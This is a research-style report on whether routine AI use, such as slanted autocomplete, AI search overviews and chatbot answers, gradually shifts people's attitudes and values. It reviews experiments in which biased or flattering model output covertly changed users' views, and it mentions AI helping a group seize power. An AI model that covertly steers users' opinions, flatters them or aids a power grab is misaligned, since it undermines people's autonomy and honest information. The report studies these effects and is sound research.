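# Do everyday uses of AI shape human values more than rare high-stakes ones?

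## What is being compared, and what counts as a change in values

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in small, routine ways. They read the AI summary above their search results, scroll through a feed that an AI system has ranked, or ask a chatbot how to word a difficult email. A few uses of AI could do grave harm in a single event, for instance if a system that helps run a power grid fails or somebody uses a model to design a weapon. Law and technical safety work concentrate on these high-stakes uses.

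Some researchers think the attention paid to rare high-stakes uses of AI is misplaced, at least where human values are concerned. They grant that a single search or suggestion changes very little, but more than a billion people use these tools every week, and most of them use the same few models. Small pushes in one direction could add up to a change in values that nobody chose.

Other researchers reply that everyday effects are weak and fade or cancel out across people. But a single high-stakes event could set values permanently. If AI helped a small group seize power, that group might decide what later generations learn to care about.

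Lawyers and writers on the long-term future use "high-risk" to mean different things. Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as sorting job applicants, and its provider has extra legal duties. In writing on the long-term future, the phrase refers to catastrophes from which humanity might never recover, and to lock-in, a state in which a set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. A biased hiring filter is high-risk only in the legal sense. In this report, "high-stakes deployment" covers both senses and means any use of AI in which one failure or misuse could do grave harm, whether or not the law lists it. "Everyday use" means routine, individually minor use, such as search, feeds, writing help and casual advice.

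### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Suppose Maria is a tenant in a city about to vote on a rent cap. She thinks the cap would reduce the number of flats to let. This is a belief, and evidence could show it to be false. Her opposition to the cap is an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. She also cares about fairness, and she judges rents, wages, school places and the division of housework by it. Fairness is one of her values, which are principles that guide her judgments across many situations.

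The psychologist Shalom Schwartz makes the same distinction in *Understanding values*, where he writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, which sets them apart from attitudes and norms. People also rank their values. Nearly everyone approves of fairness, security and freedom, but people mostly disagree about which should take priority. So Maria's values can change without her dropping any of them, for example if she comes to rank fairness below self-reliance.

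Attitudes change more easily than values, and they can change while values stay the same. A chatbot might show Maria a study in which rent caps did not reduce supply. She changes her mind and votes for rent caps, out of the same concern for fairness she had before. An experiment that recorded only her vote would show a large effect. To detect a change in her values, a researcher would need to find that her views on wages, schools and taxes had all shifted in the same direction, or ask about her principles directly and repeatedly over some time.

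### Drift and legitimate change of mind

*Value drift* here means gradual change in the values of a person or population that they did not choose and might not endorse on reflection. How the change came about therefore matters as much as the values that result. Not every change in values is a loss. People's values change as they grow up, argue, travel, and have children, and few would call societies' rejection of slavery drift.

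Maria might come to rank self-reliance above fairness in several ways. She might suspect that her views are too simple, volunteer at a debt-advice centre, and spend a year arguing with the other volunteers. She might join a closed group that cuts her off from her friends and rewards only agreement. Or her feed and her writing assistant might favour the language of self-reliance for two years, without her noticing and without anyone at the companies intending it. The first way looks fine and the second does not. The third is harder to judge because nobody coerced her, but she did not set out to change and could hardly stop a process she had not noticed.

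One way to sort these cases is by how far the person directed the process and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a workshop on AI and moral psychology, sets out the general position that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which kind occurs. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, put more weight on endorsement, separating a change that somebody would endorse after further deliberation from a deterioration due to pressure or manipulation.

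These tests can disagree. A convert whom a closed group has manipulated may sincerely endorse the result, since she now judges by her new values. That is a reason to look at the process. But a person might also come to a better outlook through a process she didn't control, and be glad of it by both her old and new standards. Neither test is easy to apply to data. As Edelman and colleagues point out, a record of choices looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. A survey taken before and after can't distinguish the causes either, since Maria's answers would shift by the same amount on all three routes.

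The workshop paper also says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. A tool that kept everyone's values exactly as they were in 2026 would fail the second requirement, but an experiment designed to detect shifts in values would miss the failure.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how such a freeze might come about, starting with what Nguyen calls value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) gives three conditions for it: an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; the agent's surroundings present an explicit expression of some value, typically simplified or quantified; and this expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

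A larger example in the same article comes from sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because different schools pursued different missions. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that kept a distinctive mission fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most gave the mission up. An ordinary magazine list changed what people entering the profession cared about, though no single reading of it would have looked important.

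Nguyen does not think capture is always bad. People get clear goals and strong motivation in exchange for the fit between their values and their own lives. Consent does not remove that loss. Somebody who buys a step counter in order to be captured by it has directed the process and can take the device off, so the case would probably pass a test of self-determination, but Nguyen would still count a loss.

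This may lead to value collapse. Nguyen's *Value Collapse*, a lecture summary, argues that values direct what people attend to and how carefully, and that very explicit values set a strict limit on what seems worth attention. Experiences that might have taught someone that a value was too narrow tend to fall outside that limit, so the person never has them and the value doesn't change.

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, applies this to feeds, search results and recommendations. White starts from the claim that targeted advertising works badly. Click-through rates on banner advertisements fell from 44 percent when the format appeared in 1994 to below 1 percent now, which is a problem for critics who say that platforms control their users. White argues that platforms can harm users without controlling them. Users who adopt likes and follower counts as goals can still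 look elsewhere, but they lose the motivation to do so. If that is right, weak persuasion in experiments does not show that everyday use leaves values unchanged.

The evidence for this is thin, though. White relies partly on a laboratory study in which people learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them down in an unrelated visual task. White concedes that such conditions do not resemble life online, and a slower visual search is very different from a narrower set of values. Extending the argument from feeds to chatbots is a further guess. A chatbot shows no follower count, but it does give a tidy, ready-made answer to a person who asks what makes a good friend, and that person may or may not adapt it.

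Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where people keep describing their values in the same words, but the criteria they use in practice change. For example, a scholar still says she loves truth but now judges each article by its citations. A questionnaire about how much she values truth would miss this change.

### How much everyday use there is

Data on how much people use AI are better than data on how it affects them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults use AI chatbots and 24 percent use one every day, based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In 2024, the share using chatbots was 33 percent, though Pew worded the question slightly differently. In the 2026 survey, 60 percent said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10 percent were not sure.

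OpenAI put the number of weekly ChatGPT users worldwide at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, as ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI left out anyone who opened an account and then sent nothing for 28 days, so these figures describe only people who used the product at least a little.

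Most of this use has no obvious connection with values. The Pew survey gives figures for nine purposes:

| Purpose | Share of US adults who use chatbots for it |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% (of employed adults) |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
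| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Counting conversations instead of people gives a different impression. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an account of a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, puts guidance at 28.3 percent of ChatGPT conversations, writing at 28.1 percent and information-seeking at 21.3 percent. Guidance presumably includes many recipes and exercise plans. Still, guidance and writing are the uses in which a slant in a model's ordinary output could plausibly influence what a person thinks is worth doing, and together they make up more than half of conversations.

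In the full version of the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 and over. Roughly seven in ten people who do not use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year. When asked about AI in general, nearly four in ten adults say they engage with it at least several times a day. This is probably an underestimate, since few people think of the algorithms that rank their feeds as AI.

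### Five quantities

Whether all this use changes values more than rare dangerous deployments do depends on five quantities:

1. how many people the influence reaches;
2. how many exposures each of them has;
3. how far one exposure moves a person;
4. how much of that movement persists;
5. whether the movements point the same way across people.

Usage data give a fair idea of the first two. The other three have to come from experiments, and researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD) so that studies with different scales can be compared. The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 SD. If the answers follow the usual bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves the median person to about the 54th percentile of the original distribution, and a shift of 1 SD moves them to about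 the 84th.

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is nearly negligible for one person, but across a population it can increase the share of people with very strong views. If views are normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of people are more than 2 SD above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.1 SD, about 2.9 percent are above the original threshold, an increase of about a quarter. Shifts of the same size in SD can also be very different changes, as with a 0.1 SD shift in attitudes towards a rent cap and a 0.1 SD shift in how important people think fairness is.

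### How small shifts add up

How far small shifts can accumulate depends on how well they persist. Suppose each week of use shifts a person's values by an amount *a*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. After two weeks the total shift is *a* + *ar*, and after *n* weeks it is *a* + *ar* + ... + *ar*ⁿ⁻¹ = *a*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). As long as *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*), where the amount lost each week equals the amount added.

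The table uses *a* = 0.01 SD, a tenth of the push just described. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *a* or *r* for everyday AI use.

| Fraction surviving each week (*r*) | Time for half of a shift to fade | Total after one year | Total after ten years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 week | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 0.90 | about 7 weeks | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
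| 0.99 | about 69 weeks | 0.41 SD | 0.99 SD | 1 SD |
| 0.999 | about 13 years | 0.51 SD | 4.1 SD | 10 SD |

The weekly push is the same in every row. With *r* at 0.90, the total shift never exceeds 0.1 SD, however many years the push continues. With *r* at 0.99, it reaches about 0.4 SD within a year and eventually approaches 1 SD. Getting the same tenfold increase from a larger push would require each week's exposure to be ten times as persuasive. Persistence therefore matters more here than the size of any one effect, since a seemingly trivial difference in *r* can greatly change the total shift.

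The formula is no longer believable in the bottom row, since no population moves by 10 SD. In practice, *a* would shrink because people get used to a message, hear from friends who disagree, and have less room to move once they have already moved a long way. The rate of forgetting probably isn't constant either. It may be fast at first and slow later, in which case a follow-up after a few days would lead us to underestimate how much of the change lasts.

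These quantities are hard to measure in experiments. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* SD. For a difference of 0.1 SD that is 1,600 people per group, which is affordable, but for 0.01 SD it is 160,000. Almost any study that looked at one week would therefore miss a weekly push of the size in the table, and a null result from such a study would be weak evidence about the total after ten years. Persistence is easier to measure. If a stronger treatment moved people by 0.1 SD, then ten weeks later about 0.035 SD would remain at *r* = 0.90 and about 0.09 SD at *r* = 0.99. Around 5,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference between these.

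The effects of everyday use can cancel out if users move in different directions. Suppose everyday use reaches half the population and moves each user by 0.1 SD, but 60 percent of the users move one way and 40 percent the other. The average user then moves by only 0.02 SD, and the average member of the population by 0.01 SD. With an even split, the average would not move at all, but the distribution of opinion could still change. If a system moves people at random, the spread of opinion widens slightly. If it pushes them further towards what they already thought, as an AI that flatters its users might, the two sides move further apart. A study that reports only averages can therefore miss a change that matters a good deal to the people in it.

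At *r* = 0.99, a single shock that moved everyone by a full SD would leave a shift of about 0.005 SD after ten years, while the weekly push of 0.01 SD would by then have moved people almost a full SD from where they began. To outweigh everyday use over decades, a single event has to raise *r* as well as move people, for instance by putting somebody in charge of the schools, courts and media that would otherwise have let the shift fade.

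## Writing assistants that suggest slanted sentences

Many email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. If someone writes to their councillor about a rent cap, the software may suggest an ending to a sentence, which has to take some position on rents. An assistant that favoured one position could change what the person sends and what they think afterwards.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them wrote with an assistant set to argue either for or against it. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the favourable assistant rated social media 0.22 SD better than people who had written alone, and people who had used the critical one rated it 0.19 SD worse.

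### Two experiments on policy questions

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, then turned to public policy. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and covers two experiments with 2,582 people. The team registered its plans in advance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group wrote without autocomplete after reading a fixed list of the model's pro-testing arguments.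 Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

In the other experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answer with that person's earlier one. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

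Participants answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who had written with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not. In the four-topic experiment, people who wrote unaided did not move from their earlier answers. Answers on scales like this often have a standard deviation (SD) between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the shift is probably about 0.3 or 0.4 SD. That is a lot for one short essay, though it would move someone who was unsure only about halfway to the next answer.

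### Why writing might change a view

People who read the fixed list of arguments changed their views less than people who used the autocomplete. If the arguments alone had caused the change, the list should have changed views about as much. One explanation is self-persuasion, in which people adopt a view because they have written it.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for this. Suppose someone has just written that standardized tests are fair to poor pupils. If she doubts it, the contradiction may cause discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and she may adjust her stated opinion to fit the essay. If she had no firm opinion, she may infer from what she wrote that she favours testing. Or the arguments for testing may be fresh in her mind when she is asked her opinion.

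Psychologists have studied the effect without AI for decades, and a large recent test had mixed results. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories assigned 4,898 people to write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. Attitudes afterwards differed between the two kinds of essay. But stressing that writing the essay was a free choice made no difference, contrary to what dissonance theory predicts. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free people said they had felt, and found that only those who reported high freedom had brought their attitudes into line with their essays. This evidence is weaker because people who feel free may also differ in other ways.

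If Pauer and colleagues are right, writing assistants are well suited to self-persuasion, because their users feel in charge. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and replayed each person's session to them. One said, "I have my free will, I hope," and was content to have drifted from a neutral stance. Most accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with, and some accepted suggestions that merely didn't contradict their views. Another participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

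Cognitive dissonance doesn't explain these accounts very well, because the writers seldom wrote against their own views. They wrote a one-sided selection of things they already half believed. This fits better with their inferring an opinion from their own text or having one side's arguments freshest in mind.

In logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, Bhat and colleagues found that the odds of an essay mentioning a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, were about four times as high when the assistant had made a single suggestion about it. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had begun. But the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and essays written with the critical one gave more space to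 addiction, bullying and loneliness than essays written alone.

This may help explain an odd result from the testing experiment. About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which might mean only that the average still shifted when the team counted them. If they did shift, people don't have to accept a suggestion to be influenced by it. They could still have written their own sentences about the points in the suggestions, or argued against those points.

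The comparison with the fixed list doesn't establish the mechanism either. Participants saw the list once, before they began writing, but saw suggestions repeatedly as they wrote, each fitted to the sentence in progress. Timing and repetition could therefore account for some of the gap. The preprint's abstract attributed part of the influence to people incorporating biased views into their own writing. The published abstract states only that easier access to the slanted information does not fully explain the effect, which is the most the design can support.

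### Noticing the slant, and being warned of it

Roughly three-quarters of the people who wrote with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 30 percent of participants noticed an imbalance when the assistant opposed their view, but only 10 percent did when it agreed with them.

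In the four-topic experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others right after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

The experiment was probably too small to show that warnings have no effect. If the 1,097 people were split evenly between writing alone, writing with the assistant but no warning, and writing with each of the two kinds of warning, each group had about 270. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 SD. The earlier survey would have made the comparison somewhat more precise, but the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a warning that cut the shift by a third.

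Still, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) also found that warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited an AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Some writers saw a pop-up notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs.

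The interviews suggest a reason. A writer who knows about the slant can reject any sentence she dislikes, but while she is judging the ideas the assistant offers, she isn't thinking of others. Mor Naaman, senior author of the 2026 experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That seems sensible, though the experiments did not test it.

### Assistants as people actually use them

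The researchers built the slant in, and in 2023 they made it strong to find out how much influence was possible. An ordinary assistant has at most a latent bias, a slant in its normal output that nobody asked for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a chatbot was more persuasive in conversation the more firmly researchers steered it towards one side. The half-point shift therefore probably overestimates the effect of an assistant that no one has steered. But Naaman says in Neuroscience News that deliberate bias has become very plausible. A company or government that chose a slant would also push all of its users the same way, so the shifts would not cancel out.

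Röttger and colleagues used ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Writers gave their opinions on British political questions, and a model turned their ratings, notes or drafts into a paragraph. The writers could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23 percent of the time, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own. Readers who did not know which paragraphs AI had helped write judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when it had helped, and 7.8 points more confident. All three models distorted readers' impressions of the writers in broadly the same ways. If people come to believe what they have written, this would make both sides more extreme, which a study of average opinion could miss.

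In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a firm view may have used it more. Both findings could be right, since a model told to defend a stance tends to strengthen it, while a model given an open question often hedges. Neither study shows whether the writers' opinions changed afterwards.

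People mostly use these tools to write emails, reports and applications, and Science News acknowledges that their influence may not matter much in a banal email. A person might write about the death penalty once in ten years, so a slant on that subject has little chance to build up.

But routine text can contain judgments. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which people were given suggested wording as they wrote evaluations of a job candidate named either John or Jennifer. When the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, evaluators offered Jennifer less money than John. When the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The suggestions changed the offers through the words evaluators used, without any argument about women at work. Many people would welcome this slant, and it worked in paperwork that seems too dull to matter.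 The experiment does not show that evaluators would treat the next female candidate differently.

A slant in tone could also recur in every message, whatever its subject. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. Someone who sends thirty AI-assisted emails a week is exposed to this slant far more than to any view on fracking. Whether that exposure makes people more optimistic, or slower to anger over an injustice, is unknown.

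The suggestions are also getting longer. Naaman points out that Gmail will now draft an entire email. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more.

### What remains after the survey

The experiments measured people's attitudes in the same session as the writing. Nobody seems to have measured them again weeks later. Dolan lists this as a limitation of the 2026 work, along with not knowing whether repeated use would compound the effect.

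The nearest evidence on how long such a shift lasts comes from conversations in which an AI openly argues a case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on attitudes was 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points five to ten months later. If a 0.3 SD shift from co-writing faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 0.04 SD.

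If the typical gap is ten months and the shift fades steadily, the earlier formula implies that about 96 percent of the shift would remain from one week to the next. With a weekly push of 0.01 SD, the total shift would then level off at roughly 0.2 SD, however many years the pushes continued. If the remaining seventh is permanent instead, the effects of weekly pushes would keep adding up. Views that people have put into their own words might also last longer than views they heard from a chatbot.

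How much this matters depends on whether the worry is about elections or long-term values. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. A shift in their views would only have to last until polling day, while a change in values over decades would have to last much longer.

It would also have to reach beyond the topic of the essay. To test this, a researcher could ask the people who wrote about the death penalty what they think of prison conditions and sentencing some months later.

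## AI summaries in search results

AI summaries in search reach anyone who looks something up, whether or not they wanted help from AI, while a writing assistant can influence only people who are writing. In Google's version, called AI Overviews, a model composes a short answer from several web pages, and Google usually places it above all the other results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 percent of them. The share was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions, and it was markedly lower on politically sensitive topics.

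Researchers knew before AI summaries that search results can influence opinion. In the search engine manipulation effect, people move towards the side favoured by the results near the top of the list. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, note that this often happens without people's awareness, and mostly to those who had no strong opinion. Before Google had AI summaries, it placed an extract from a single website, called a featured snippet, above its results. These snippets can also shift attitudes, according to *From SERPs to Sound* (2026).

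### Adding a summary to a page of results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the headlines and extracts on the page, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. People without a summary could therefore read the same facts, but without the added emphasis on one side.

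Attitudes moved about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.25 standard deviations, towards the summary's position. Intentions, such as whether people planned to drink raw milk, moved less, and so did support for policies such as restricting its sale.

| Outcome | Shift after a summary of benefits | Shift after a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
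| Intended behaviour | 0.09 SD (not significant) | 0.21 SD |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 SD (not significant) | 0.23 SD |

Warnings seem to have carried over into intentions and policy more than good news did, but the differences between the two columns could be due to chance.

The researchers expected a summary at the top of the page to have more influence because people tend to rely too heavily on the first information they get, which psychologists call anchoring, and also remember it better. Position did affect attitudes, though clearly only for summaries of harms, and it had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support. The estimates imply that a summary in the middle of the page had between half and two-thirds of the effect of one at the top. Most of the influence is therefore more likely to come from sparing people the work of weighing twelve conflicting results than from the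 summary's position.

People who knew little about a topic moved further after reading about its benefits, while familiarity made little difference to the effect of warnings. Participants who trusted AI more also tended to move further. But the survey measured familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so those impressed by the summary might have reported more trust in AI because of it.

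*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) later reported a different result about trust. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system and, separately, whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly flattering. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased information, while those who believed in the machine heuristic, roughly the idea that machines are more objective and accurate than people, were more susceptible. Xu, Dash and colleagues had asked how far people trusted AI to provide accurate information, which is close to the machine heuristic, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

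The main purpose of the voting experiment was to separate the effects of bias and flattery, which can occur together in a chatbot's answers. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who had already encountered ranked-choice voting resisted both. If the result holds for other topics, removing all flattery from a biased search tool would leave most of its influence on attitudes in place.

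### Text that nobody asked to slant

The researchers chose the slant in both of these experiments. Testing what a model writes when nobody tells it which side to take would better reflect everyday use, because ordinary users don't ask for a slant.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read accounts from Wikipedia, and others read accounts by GPT-4o, which had written a default version as "a historian and teacher", a version with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues,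 such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

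The default account had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. This is latent bias, which the writing-assistant experiments could not measure. GPT-4o also tended to frame many similar events in liberal terms, even when it was not told to write as a historian. Anyone who asks it about a strike, such as a pupil doing homework, would therefore get something like the default text.

The opinions that changed were also broader than what participants had read, since they concerned strikes in general rather than the Seattle strikers. A view on strikes is closer to a principle than a view on raw milk is, but it is still some way from a value such as fairness.

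The estimate is uncertain, however. The rule of thumb used earlier suggests that, with about 480 people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 SD or larger. The effect of the default text was smaller than that. The researchers also found no significant effect of the default text among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. Two events are too few to represent history in general, and newer models may lean differently.

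It is also hard to say which text was slanted, because the experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia and included no neutral account. This matters less for the question of value drift, because if readers switch to a source that leaves them 0.14 SD more liberal than their old one, opinion will move regardless of which source was closer to the truth.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, looked for latent bias in conversation. They asked 1,500 people whether they supported various policies. Before answering some of the questions, people talked with a chatbot for at least three minutes. Two-thirds of the messages they sent were requests for information. After a conversation, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model gave when asked, and the effect was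 larger on immigration and policing. Following politics closely did not protect them. But the researchers had picked a model with extreme views on each topic, so a typical model would probably move people less.

In the same paper, the researchers compared the positions of 31 models with those of American voters and politicians. Many models looked moderate overall because their strong positions on different issues offset each other. Mistral Nemo's positions, for example, were strongly liberal on healthcare and immigration and strongly conservative on gun control and police. A person who took all her questions to that model might be nudged left on one issue and right on another, so several of her attitudes could change without a consistent shift in the principles behind them.

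### When people stop at the summary

Participants in the mock-page experiment could not click on anything, but real searchers can open the sources and see what the summary left out. In a field experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured how often searchers still do so. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer, and used a browser extension to follow each of them for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

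Overviews appeared in about 42 percent of searches. According to revised figures that Agarwal and Sen give in an article for *ProMarket*, an overview reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8 percent and increased the share of searches with no such click by 34.5 percent. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. Links inside overviews replaced few of the lost clicks, accounting for about 8 percent of all clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found even fewer clicks on these links in browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Only 1 percent of visits to a page with an overview led to a click on a source it cited.

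Publishers worry about these figures because they lose advertising revenue. For people's opinions, the more important consequence is that the summary becomes their only source. Someone who opens three websites about rent caps learns who wrote each one and may notice that they disagree. If she stops at the summary, she sees only the considerations it includes and has nothing to compare it with.

People were not reading very widely before AI overviews, though. In the first draft of Agarwal and Sen's paper, 54 percent of the affected searches ended without a click to an outside site when the extension hid the overview, compared with 72 percent when it was visible. The overview therefore kept people from visiting a website in about 18 of every 100 affected searches. In more than half, they would not have gone past the results page anyway, but they would have seen extracts there from several sites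 that might contradict one another.

More than 95 percent of the people in the first two groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure, and the two groups were equally satisfied with Google. AI Mode seems to reduce clicks more than the overviews do, to 0.36 per search from 0.52 with ordinary Google. That comparison is less reliable because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or avoided using it.

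Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks but did not ask people what they believed about the topics they had looked up. Bink and colleagues asked about beliefs in a smaller experiment with 261 people. Each participant used a working search engine, with results they could open, to find out whether a medical treatment works, such as traction for lower back pain. With ordinary results, 65.9 percent answered correctly. When the page also had an overview that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, 43.2 percent answered correctly, and participants were about as confident as the others. The share who opened any result was 85.2 percent without the overview and 64.2 percent with it.

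This largely answers the objection that people in the mock-page study were influenced only because they could not click. Here the sources were one click away, and many people didn't open them. Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who opened none, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways.

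### Accurate summaries

Bink and colleagues deliberately made their overviews wrong, but most real overviews are not wrong. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked 98,020 claims from the overviews they collected against the pages cited. They found that 4.1 percent of the claims conflicted with the cited page, and the page did not address another 7 percent. On average, the cited websites were also more credible than the other results on the first page. Political searches may be an exception, though the difference is very small. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that 11.4 percent of the sources in overviews on political queries had questionable credibility ratings, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results. A person who reads only the overview could easily end up better informed than one who opens only the first link.

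The best evidence that AI can inform people as well as a search engine comes from trials by the UK AI Security Institute, which involved 2,858 people in all. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had British participants research issues such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount, and the chatbot users took about 10 percent less time. In a further trial, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no difference.

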